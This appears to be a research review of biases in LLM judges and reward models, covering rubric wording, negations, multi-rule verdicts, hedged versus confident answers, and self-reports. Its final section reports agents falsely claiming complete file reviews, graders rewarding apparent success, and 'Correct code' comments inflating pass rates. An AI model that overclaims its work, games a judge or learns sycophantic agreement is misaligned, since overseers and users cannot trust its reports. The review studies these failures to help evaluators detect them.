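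Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If a rubric adds one point to all eight scores, the advantages stay the same. But suppose four answers agree with the user, four correct the user, and all eight would otherwise score 4. If the rubric gives the agreeing answers one extra point, their advantage is about +1 and the correcting answers' advantage is about −1. Half a point would have the same effect because the formula divides by the standard deviation. Even a slight preference in the judge can therefore steer training when the answers are otherwise tied.

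The trained models then answered 3,328 messages designed to elicit agreement. Models trained on the rubrics that emphasized the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for the opposite rubrics, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. Models trained with the neutral judge did so in 37.89% of cases, only about two points less than with the emphasized rubrics. The gap between emphasized and opposite rubrics was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It was still growing, from 1.66 points at step 500 to 2.95 at step 1,000.

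Each model's rate has a sampling error of about ±1.6 points, so a single pair proves little. The consistency across all 20 pairs is better evidence, but the researchers had selected these values to produce the effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 random values, some gaps were positive and others negative. Rubrics for "intellectual objectivity" and "clinical precision", for example, reduced inappropriate agreement. The experiment shows that a rubric can teach a model to agree too much, but not how often ordinary rubrics do so. It also used only one small model.

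A careful reader could see that these rubrics changed the standard. The opposite rubrics weren't neutral either. The opposite of the supportiveness rubric rewarded doubt and criticism, although it limited challenges to "warranted" ones. A neutral rubric would reward agreement with a correct claim and correction of a wrong one.

### Negatives and loaded words

Some wording causes mistakes without changing the standard. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) had six low-cost models judge support conversations against 12 criteria in Korean and English, each written as an affirmative sentence and as a negated one with the same meaning. The verdicts on the two forms differed in 14.1% of cases with Korean rubrics and 12.1% with English ones. Verdicts differed about as often between a rule stated with a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice") and the same rule stated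 with an exception.

In one case, a Korean criterion stated that the counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counselor had summarized, but it applied the rule backwards and marked the criterion as violated.

The rates of 14.1% and 12.1% include some noise, because Han and Kim did not subtract the verdict changes that occur when the same test is repeated. The criterion in the example is also a double negative, and a plain "must not" may cause less trouble. A model drafted all the criteria and 144 of the 204 conversations, and the other 60 were translations of real ones. No person labelled the correct verdicts, so the study measures consistency, not accuracy. A larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, changed its verdict between the affirmative and negated forms in only 3.5% of the constructed Korean test cases, and in none when the rubric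 was in English. Even so, affirmative wording has no downside, and Han and Kim recommend it where possible.

Individual words may also affect verdicts. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdict from the text of a criterion, without the answer. On medical criteria, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on met and unmet criteria) was 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge more often marked criteria as unmet when they contained "fail", "pass" or "not", and as met when they contained affirmative verbs.

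This correlation doesn't show that the words caused the verdicts, because criteria with "not" or "justification" may be harder to meet. Bagaria and colleagues therefore reversed the meaning of 1,000 criteria and kept the answers the same. The verdict reversed for only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% from another. In most of the other cases, the judge marked both the criterion and its opposite as unmet.

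The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and dated model, and some of the reversals may have been inexact. If "names the drug and the dose" becomes "names neither the drug nor the dose", an answer that names only the drug fails both versions. A test with reversed criteria needs the exact opposite, which here is "leaves out the drug, the dose or both".

### Rules that a judge reads together

A judge can apply the same rule differently depending on which other rules appear with it. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The judges assessed each rule both alone and as part of the full set. Depending on the judge, verdicts shifted significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, almost always towards finding no violation.

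In one conversation, an assistant told a user that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57 rules.

The study had no answer key, so it can't show which reading was right. Other rules may be a good reason to apply "be concise" less strictly, but they are a weaker reason to relax the rule that a model should act within an agreed scope of autonomy. The judges applied that rule more leniently in the full set too.

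Liao and colleagues also measured how often the verdict on the full set of rules contradicted the separate verdicts, counting a violation of any one rule as a violation of the set. The two disagreed in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Some of this increase is expected because false alarms accumulate. If each separate check wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time, independently of the others, 57 checks will produce at least one false alarm in 44% of conversations. A judge may therefore be too lenient when it judges the rules together, and too strict when it judges them separately and every one must pass.

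The paper tested three remedies:

- Making the judge give a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict reduced contradictions for three judges but increased them for two others.
- Training one judge, Gemma 4 31B, to match its separate verdicts cut contradictions from 71% of conversations to 38%.
- Revising the rules with the help of a model fixed 18% and 21% of conversations in the two best versions, and introduced contradictions in 4%.

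Both revised sets added rules about which rules take priority and when exemptions apply. These help when criteria conflict, but an exemption also changes the standard, so a person has to check that the judge has not become more consistent by following rules nobody wanted.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Asking a judge for more than a verdict can also change the verdict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), five models decided whether short Python programs met their requirements. The first prompt asked for only a verdict, and the second also asked for a brief explanation. The third, which was the longest, asked for a verdict first and then, if it was NO, an explanation and corrected code. On one set of problems, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs with the first prompt, 58.5% with the second and 73.2% with the third.

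When Farrag repeated the experiment with six newer models in November 2026, the effect was much smaller. The table shows the average share of correct programs that the models rejected. The last two rows also include programs translated into Java.

| Models and scoring | Verdict only | Explanation and fix | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 18.8 |
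| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 5.4 |
| Farrag's models, after an audit of the labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 |
| Farrag's models, after a further check against the requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% | 2.2 |

The longer prompt pushed verdicts towards FAIL. In the audited set, 158 verdicts on correct programs changed from PASS to FAIL and only 22 changed the other way. The share of faulty programs that the judges passed barely fell, from 1.0% to 0.8%.

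One possible cause is that the longest prompt requires extra work only after a NO, which may suggest that the judge should find something to repair. This can't be the whole explanation, because the middle prompt, under which the judge had to explain why the code did or did not meet the requirement, already accounted for 3.4 of the 5.4 points in Farrag's audited results.

Explanations and fixes are still useful to developers. When Farrag's models correctly rejected a faulty program, 93.1% of their proposed fixes passed the tests. A sensible compromise, which neither study tested, is to record the verdict from a short prompt, then ask for an explanation and a fix in a separate request.

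### A procedure for neutral wording

A neutral rubric can be strict or lenient, as long as its author chooses the standard deliberately and states it openly, without hints that favor one verdict. The author should therefore start by deciding which errors matter and what the judge should do in borderline cases.

1. Ask which verdict holds. "Decide whether this answer is PASS or FAIL" is better than "Confirm that this answer is correct" or "Find the error in this answer". The support for this step is indirect. Brown and colleagues found that telling a judge that faults were present moved it much more than asking it to check for them, and other studies found that yes/no questions made models lean towards "no". None of these studies changed only the opening question of a PASS/FAIL rubric. Nor would the warning line that helped judges resist a reviewer's note necessarily correct a leading question.

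2. State the PASS and FAIL conditions with equal care. Together they should cover every possible answer, and no answer should meet both. Words such as "serious" need a definition or an example, because changes in the threshold moved more verdicts than anything else in Weng and colleagues' experiment. Conditions should be affirmative where possible, which has support from Han and Kim. If criteria can conflict, the rubric should specify which one takes priority, as in the revised rules of Liao and colleagues. These experiments show that threshold, order and sentence form can move verdicts, but not that balanced conditions make a judge more accurate.

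3. Remove praise and presuppositions. "This expert answer" presupposes quality, and "explain what the answer gets wrong" presupposes a fault. The rubric should also not reward warmth or agreement unless the developer wants to measure them, and then they should have a separate score. The training experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues supports removing instructions to validate the user. Removing milder praise is only reasonable, since none of these studies tested it.

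4. Name the evidence that each verdict requires. For a PASS, the judge might have to point to the part of the answer that meets each condition. For a FAIL, it should name the condition and quote the passage that breaks it, or identify what is missing. Nearly half of the mistaken rejections that Jin and Chen analyzed claimed a logic error, often without an example of the code failing, and another 14% relied on a requirement that the judge had invented. But the evidence for this remedy is weak. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, a checklist that demanded evidence for every requirement before a PASS did worse than no defense. Asking for evidence on both sides is a reasonable response to that result, but it is untested, and Farrag's findings suggest that any request for an explanation could itself make a judge stricter.

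5. Test the rubric against a mirrored version, which has the same standard but puts FAIL where the original puts PASS. The studies of rewording support this as a way to detect a problem. They don't show that a rubric which passes the test will give correct verdicts.

### Rewriting a leading rubric

Suppose a company wants to grade replies from its customer-service assistant. The judge receives the customer's question, the warranty policy and the assistant's reply. The invented rubric on the left has faults that the procedure is meant to catch.

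| Leading line | Problem | Neutral line |
|---|---|---|
| "You are reviewing a reply from our top-rated support assistant." | Praises the candidate | "You will read a customer's question, our warranty policy and a reply." |
| "Confirm that the reply is accurate and helpful." | Presupposes a PASS | "Decide whether the reply is PASS or FAIL under the conditions below." |
| "A good reply supports the customer's view and avoids needless contradiction." | Rewards agreement with a mistaken customer | "If the customer's claim conflicts with the policy, the reply gives the policy's position." |
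| "The reply should not fail to mention anything that isn't optional." | Uses a double negative and leaves the required content vague | "The reply answers the question and gives the deadline for a claim." |
| "Only fail the reply if it contains a serious error." | Defines only FAIL and leaves "serious" open | "PASS: the reply meets both conditions above, and the policy supports everything it states about coverage, cost and deadlines. FAIL: the reply misses at least one of these three conditions." |
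| "If you fail the reply, explain why and write a better one." | Asks for extra work only after a FAIL | "For either verdict, quote the parts of the policy and the reply that decide it, or name what is missing." |

The company can ask for a corrected reply in a separate request after a FAIL. If it also cares about warmth, it can score tone separately, without letting that score affect the verdict.

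Rewording the fifth line can't settle which errors the company should allow. The original rubric allowed minor errors, while the new one fails any unsupported statement about coverage, cost or deadlines. If the company wants to allow some of these errors, it should list them, for example a repair cost that is wrong by less than one dollar. Otherwise, the pass rate may drop after the rewrite because the standard is stricter, and the company could mistake the drop for the removal of a bias.

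To measure the effect of the leading language alone, the company can make another version of the original rubric that keeps "serious error" and removes only the praise and the word "confirm". Any change in verdicts beyond chance would then come from those two edits.

### Testing the mirrored version

The mirrored rubric asks whether the reply is "FAIL or PASS" and lists the FAIL conditions first. A reply fails if it does at least one of these things:

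- contradicts the policy, or goes beyond it, on coverage, cost or deadlines
- leaves out the policy's position when the customer's claim conflicts with it
- leaves the question unanswered
- omits the deadline for a claim

A reply passes if it does none of them. This rule is the exact complement of the original conditions, so every reply should receive the same verdict under both versions. The company should still have a person compare the two, because a small difference in meaning would look like a fault in the judge.

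The test can follow the design of Bellibatlu and colleagues, with human labels added. The judge grades 200 labelled replies twice with the original rubric and twice with the mirrored one. If the two original runs differ on 8 replies and the two mirrored runs on 10, rerunning the same rubric changes an average of 9 verdicts. If the first original run and the first mirrored run differ on 24, rewording has changed about 15 more verdicts than rerunning alone, or 7.5% of the 200.

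The direction of the 24 changes shows whether one version is more lenient. If 12 replies pass only with the original and 12 only with the mirrored version, the judge is sensitive to wording, but neither version is more lenient. If 20 pass only with the original and 4 only with the mirrored version, the original pass rate is eight points higher. McNemar's test gives (|20 − 4| − 1)² / 24, or about 9.4, well above the threshold of 3.84. The human labels show which version is more accurate. If 15 of those 20 replies are wrong, the original wording is too lenient.

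The labels are also necessary when the two versions agree, because a judge can pass the same wrong reply under both. If the versions often disagree, the company can rewrite the conditions that cause most of the disagreements, or run both versions and have a person decide the replies where they differ. Weng and colleagues suggest studying whether a group of equivalent rubrics would give more stable verdicts, but have not tested this.

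## Confident and hedged versions of the same answer

Even under a neutral rubric, a candidate can give the same answer with more or less confidence. Asked for Australia's capital, it can write "Canberra", "It is definitely Canberra" or "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra". All three name the right city, so a judge that grades only correctness should pass them all.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, the first benchmark for this problem. Newer models have replaced all five judges it tested, so its reported rates are out of date. The design is still useful because it compares both confident and hedged answers with a plain version.

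### Adding certainty or doubt to graded answers

The larger part of EMBER contains 2,000 answers to factual questions. GPT-4 wrote half and Microsoft's Bing chat assistant wrote the other half. People had already marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o made two more versions of every answer, one with a strengthener such as "I am confident" and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure". The researchers took the 20 most common strengtheners and 20 most common hedges that an earlier study had found in LLM output, and used each in proportion to how common it was. They then checked the results by hand and edited about 2%.

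Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the candidate answer, and replied "Yes" or "No". The table shows the shares of GPT-4's 844 correct answers and 156 wrong answers that each judge passed.

| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, strengthened | Correct, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, strengthened | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
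| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |

GPT-4o mainly penalized hedging. Hedges changed 19.4% of its verdicts on correct answers from PASS to FAIL and only 0.4% from FAIL to PASS, a difference far too large to be chance. It also penalized hedging in wrong answers, which made its verdicts on them more accurate. Overall, GPT-4o would pass 81% of the plain answers and 64% of the hedged ones, although 84.4% were correct in both cases. The penalty was smaller on the Bing assistant's correct answers, where the pass rate fell from 88.9% to 82.3%.

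In the table, strengtheners never raised the share of answers that passed and usually lowered it a little. With the Bing assistant's wrong answers, they raised the false pass rate of two judges, but only by about one point. Most judges therefore favored plain answers most, then strengthened ones, then hedged ones. One reason may be that a plain statement already sounds sure, so "I am confident that" adds words but little certainty. Some additions are also awkward, such as a statement that 5 seconds is "very confidently" the same as 5,000 milliseconds.

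The paper mistakenly describes GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that preferred answers with these phrases. For this judge alone, the main results table swaps the figures for correct and wrong answers. The figures above combine the two sets of questions that the appendix reports separately, and they show a small penalty on hedged correct answers.

Some of the hedges may also have changed the answer's meaning as well as its tone. About a fifth of them were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" or "seems unlikely", which a judge could read as declining to answer or as denying the claim. EMBER doesn't break down its results by phrase, and in principle these three could account for GPT-4o's whole drop on GPT-4's answers. The judge prompt did not specify how to treat an answer that begins with a disclaimer and then gives the right name.

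The penalty for hedging doesn't seem to come from doubt about the facts. Hedges lowered GPT-4o's pass rate for GPT-4's correct answers by 21.8 points on TriviaQA, where it passed 98.4% of the plain versions, and by 16.0 points on the other question set, where it passed 86.0%. If the judge used tone only to settle cases it found difficult, the drop should have been larger on the second set. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern, with drops of 55.3 and 37.8 points.

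### Hedged right answers against confident wrong ones

The second part of EMBER tests preference evaluation without a reference answer. It has 823 pairs (the appendix counts 832), each with one right and one wrong response to an instruction. In one example, the right response tentatively gives 53 as the first prime number above 50, while the wrong one gives 51 "with a high degree of certainty". Each response comes in plain, strengthened and hedged versions, which makes nine combinations per pair. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

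The table shows how often the judges picked the right response in four of those combinations.

| Judge | Both plain | Right hedged, wrong strengthened | Right hedged, wrong plain | Right strengthened, wrong plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 52.2% | 46.8% | 67.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 63.4% | 58.0% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 75.8% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 88.8% | 86.3% | 89.8% |
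| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.3% | 88.3% | 90.9% |

When a hedged right answer was paired with a confident wrong one, Llama-3-8B did little better than chance, while GPT-4o's accuracy fell only three points. Every judge did even worse when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was plain, so a test that pairs hedged right answers only with emphatically confident wrong ones can underestimate how much judges penalize hedging. When both answers had the same tone, all five judges stayed within four points of their accuracy on plain answers.

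Hedges had a larger effect when the judge had fewer other grounds for choosing between answers. In another experiment, Llama-3-70B compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, where both or neither could be correct. It preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to them. A developer who ranked the models this way would have put the weaker one first just because the stronger one expressed doubt.

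### Human graders and two prompt changes

The researchers also gave people 100 of the factual answers, along with the references. Three people graded the plain versions, three others the strengthened ones and three more the hedged ones. Their average accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%. This is good evidence against a human penalty as large as GPT-4o's, which is about 10 points of accuracy across both sets of answers, but it doesn't rule out one as small as Llama-3-70B's. Hosking and colleagues' raters did respond to tone, but they had to find the errors without an answer key, so the two results don't conflict.

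EMBER tests two changes to the prompt in its appendix, with Llama-3-70B as the only judge. One adds a warning that expressions of certainty or doubt "may be deceiving", and the other adds an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows how many points of accuracy the judge lost to hedging under each prompt.

| Prompt | Hedged right answer against strengthened wrong one | Hedged correct GPT-4 answer, graded alone |
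|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Warning | 9.4 | 4.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.3 | 13.6 |

Both changes helped when the judge compared answers in pairs, but neither reduced the penalty on hedged correct answers graded alone, and reasoning made that penalty more than four times as large. The paper's conclusion that both changes improve robustness therefore doesn't hold for grading answers one at a time, which is how a pass rate is produced. A likely explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that reasoning makes the judge more likely to count the hedge as a fault, but in a pair also helps it detect the mistake in the other answer.

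### Scores on longer answers

Zhou and colleagues tested a wider range of judges with JudgeBiasBench, which uses human-rated pairs from the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset. In the assertiveness pairs described earlier, the better answer sounds less sure than the worse one. For the sycophancy test, the rewriting removed agreement and flattery from the better answer and added them to the worse one, and 295 of 500 pairs passed the same filter. To limit the effect of length, neither answer in an original pair could be more than about twice as long as the other.

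Two people checked 16 finished pairs of each kind. They found the intended tone in 15 of the assertiveness pairs but only 13 of the sycophancy pairs, so the sycophancy scores may be slightly too low. They also judged that the better answer was still better in 15 of the assertiveness pairs and all 16 sycophancy pairs.

The table gives the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong, for a selection of the 18 judges. The accuracy column gives each judge's accuracy on the original versions of the assertiveness pairs.

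| Judge | Kind | Accuracy before rewriting | Harmful flips, assertiveness | Harmful flips, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General-purpose | 87.2% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | Reward model | 86.0% | 6.3% | 13.7% |
| o4-mini | General-purpose | 88.6% | 10.3% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General-purpose | 88.3% | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | General-purpose | 75.5% | 17.7% | 26.9% |
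| Llama-3.1 8B Base RM | Reward model | 80.1% | 20.6% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General-purpose | 67.5% | 35.3% | 39.7% |
| Selene-1-Mini 8B | Trained to judge | 80.1% | 43.8% | 30.0% |
| Prometheus-7B | Trained to judge | 64.1% | 68.4% | 45.4% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't reliably predict how it handles tone. Selene-1-Mini and the Llama reward model were equally accurate before the rewriting, but the change of tone overturned twice as many of Selene's correct verdicts. The two models in the table built specifically for judging also had much higher rates of overturned correct verdicts than Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size.

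The low scores are harder to interpret because they include verdicts that would have changed anyway. Zhou and colleagues report flips in both directions only as totals across all twelve biases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 384 harmful flips and 291 helpful ones, so much of its 5.9% could be noise. Prometheus-7B had 1,251 harmful flips and 352 helpful ones.

### Short answers and reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in two of the same reward models. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of multiple-choice questions. With the hedge, the rate at which five reward models scored the correct answer above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. It fell by 27.1 points for Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, which had one of the lowest assertiveness scores on JudgeBiasBench,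 and by 23.1 points for the related Skywork-V2 Qwen3-8B, which scored 7.0% on that benchmark.

The length of the answers probably explains much of this difference. A hedge is most of the text in a one-line answer, but a few softer phrases are only a small part of what the reward model scores in a long reply about code or history. The JudgeBiasBench filter may also have removed some of the pairs on which tone has the strongest effect. A single score for "confidence bias" is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the answers that produced it.

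The four newer reward models scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half of the time in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. This preference for plain answers also depended little on whether the model could answer the question. Even on questions where Skywork-V2 Llama 8B had ranked the plain answers wrongly, it scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version 87% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset.

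### Judges from 2026

The best recent result comes from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used 500 pairs of right and wrong answers based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model rewrote the wrong answers with phrases such as "It is definitively established that" and the right ones with phrases such as "It is possible that". Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the right answer in 99.0% of pairs, Gemma 4 26B in 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b in 92.4%.

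The judges did not grade plain versions of these answers, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors came from tone. But tone can't have caused more errors than each judge made in total, which was 1% (five in 500) for Opus 4.6 and about 7% to 8% for the other two. These are well-known questions, and tone may matter more on harder ones.

A warning that described the bias raised gpt-oss-120b to 96.0% and Gemma 4 to 96.4%, and left Opus 4.6 unchanged. Asking each judge to check its first verdict for this bias had about the same effect. But the confident answer was wrong in every pair, so a judge could improve just by distrusting confidence. The test would also need pairs in which the confident answer is right to show that the warning makes a judge fairer.

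These judges made more mistakes when the wrong answers included invented citations and academic jargon, with Opus 4.6 right in 78.8% of pairs and Gemma 4 in only 51.0%. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), by contrast, when a fabricated citation changed a verdict, the judge moved away from the answer containing it 89% of the time. For emotional rewrites, the figure was 97%. As with the strengtheners in EMBER, language meant to make an answer more persuasive can count against it.

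Newer judges are still swayed by irrelevant cues. Across twelve tests by Lukassen and colleagues, which included emotional tone and majority opinions, the median LLM judge from 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A judge's release date therefore isn't enough to show that it resists confident wording, which has to be tested directly.

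Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found that confidence cues could sway both a judge's choice between two otherwise identical summaries and its explanation of that choice. They warn that having the judge reason through a list of criteria can make this worse, because the judge can fit its reasons to a preference it already has. In their alternative, the judge writes notes on each criterion with quotations from the source, then scores the summaries based on those notes, which it cannot edit. This made verdicts markedly less sensitive to cues.

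LLM judges may even prefer hedges when they rate image descriptions. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset of descriptions rated by GPT-4V, an older model that reads images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred descriptions contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. Phrases such as "appears to be" are normal in careful image descriptions, where they suggest close observation more than ignorance. This is only a correlation, since the preferred descriptions could also have been better in other ways. But the paper also reports that LLM judges can reward longer, more hedged responses when the visual content stays the same.

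### When confidence is evidence

Relying on tone isn't always a bias. If a candidate model tends to sound more confident when it is right, its tone is evidence of correctness, which is useful to a judge that can't check the answer.

Suppose that 70% of a candidate's answers are correct, and that it uses confident wording in 80% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a confident answer is correct is

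(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.757

and for an answer without confident wording it is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.538

Despite this difference, a judge with nothing else to go on should pass both answers, because each is more likely right than wrong. Tone would decide the verdict only if the other evidence was more evenly balanced. For example, if half of the answers were correct, the probability of being correct would be 0.571 for a confident answer and 0.333 for a hedged one. Passing only the confident answers would then give the right verdict 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

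In real candidate answers, a hedge is a fairly useful warning of error, but the absence of one is only weak evidence of correctness. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and one that left out a key detail. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. About 56% of all answers were correct, compared with 60% of those without a hedge and 36% of those with one. A judge without a reference answer would be roughly in line with these figures if it penalized doubt and gave little credit for certainty.

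This defence fails when the judge has the reference answer. Suppose that comparing an answer with the reference leaves the judge 99% sure that it is correct. In the invented example, unconfident wording is half as common in correct answers as in wrong ones, so it halves the odds from 99:1 to 49.5:1, and the judge should still be 98% sure. This calculation doesn't justify GPT-4o's drop from 92.7% to 73.7% in EMBER, where the reference was in the prompt. GPT-4o also lost much less to hedging in the pairs, where it had no reference and tone could have been useful. Llama-3-70B's results fit the defence better, since its penalty was small with the reference and larger without it.

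Confident wording also becomes a poor guide to correctness when candidates learn to sound sure. If training leads a candidate to use confident wording in 98% of both its correct and its wrong answers, a confident answer is correct with probability 0.70, the same as the share of correct answers overall. A judge that still relies on the earlier link between confidence and correctness would put it at 0.757. Raters' preference for confident answers is one source of such training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) identifies another in tests that mark answers only as right or wrong, because they reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. If the judge's scores are used to train the candidate, rewarding confident wording will gradually make it less informative.

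Even without such training, a judge rarely has the information to interpret a particular candidate's hedges. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B hedged 39% of its wrong answers and Nemotron 3 Super only 18%, although their error rates on complete questions differed by no more than about two percentage points. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that models don't reliably use different phrases for different levels of internal confidence, and that the confidence behind a given phrase changes with the task and its difficulty. A judge that applies one rule to every hedge can therefore rank two equally accurate candidates by their writing style.

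Confidence does belong in the grade when the task is to express it well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests telling the candidate how sure it must be before it answers. For a threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" only if the candidate is more than 75% likely to be right. The paper notes that LLM graders may sometimes mark an incorrect bluff as correct, which would weaken the incentive not to guess. The rubric also has to specify whether "I'm not sure, but 53" counts as an answer.

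Training can make stated confidence more informative too. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains a model to give a numerical confidence with each answer, and combines the reward for correctness with a penalty based on the Brier score. This score is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%. A judge without a reference answer could reasonably give some weight to such a model's confidence, as long as someone had checked that it was accurate on similar questions.

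Fein and colleagues propose a ranking that accounts for both correctness and honest doubt. An unhedged correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then an unhedged wrong one. If correctness is graded pass/fail, this means both correct answers pass and both wrong answers fail. A developer who also wants to reward well-placed doubt can score it separately.

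## Candidates that declare their own work correct

A judge can check a self-report, at least in principle, unlike a strengthener such as "undoubtedly", which claims nothing about the work. "I have refunded your ticket" is true or false however confident it sounds, and the database would show whether the refund was made. Confidence and self-reports often occur together, but each can occur without the other. "I think the refund went through" is a hedged self-report, and "definitely Canberra" is a confident answer without a self-report.

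As with tone, a judge can give some weight to self-reports without being biased. It errs when it gives them more weight than the agent's track record justifies, or when it relies on them over the available evidence.

### How often agents misreport their work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) asked agents to review collections of files and report how much they had covered. The five tasks included auditing security and vetting mathematical proofs. All the files fitted into each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent had received at least one line unique to it, then compared the touched files with the agent's final report.

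Twelve models left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. Claude Fable 5 made an explicit false claim in 73.6% of its incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 did so in only 9.8% of its own, but left the gap unmentioned in another 65.9%.

An agent's claim of a complete review was weak evidence that it had done one. Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 409, so even if they also made the claim in all 366 complete runs, it would have been true less than half the time. Agents that made false claims missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file.

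These rates don't apply to agent work in general, because the researchers made the tasks demanding after finding that simpler sets of tasks didn't reliably produce false claims. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the reports, but it had the record of touched files, so it didn't have to rely on the agent's account.

Judges may have helped create the problem. Smyth and colleagues suggest that an evaluator who can't verify the work may rate an honest admission below a false claim of completion, and that training on these ratings then discourages honesty. They didn't test this, but they point out that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reduced those claims by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete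 runs.

### "Correct code" at the top of a program

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested a two-word self-report, the comment "Correct code". For each of five programming languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they collected 200 problems from beginners' contests, each with one correct and one wrong program written by people. They deleted every comment from the programs, then made a second version of each with "Correct code" at the top. Six judges read the task and the program, reasoned about the code and gave a verdict, without tests or a reference solution.

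The table averages the results over the five languages.

| Judge | True pass rate, no comment | True pass rate, with comment | False pass rate, no comment | False pass rate, with comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.5% | 92.8% | 40.5% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 88.0% | 34.8% | 44.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.0% | 82.3% | 20.6% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 20.8% | 43.3% |
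| GPT-4o mini | 43.8% | 54.9% | 10.5% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | 54.1% | 9.9% | 34.4% |

All of these judges are now outdated, but the comment raised the pass rate for both correct and wrong programs, for every judge in every language. This is hard to see in overall accuracy because half of the programs were correct, so gains on those offset losses on the wrong ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 70.6%, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 55.5% to 59.8% because it had been failing most of the correct programs.

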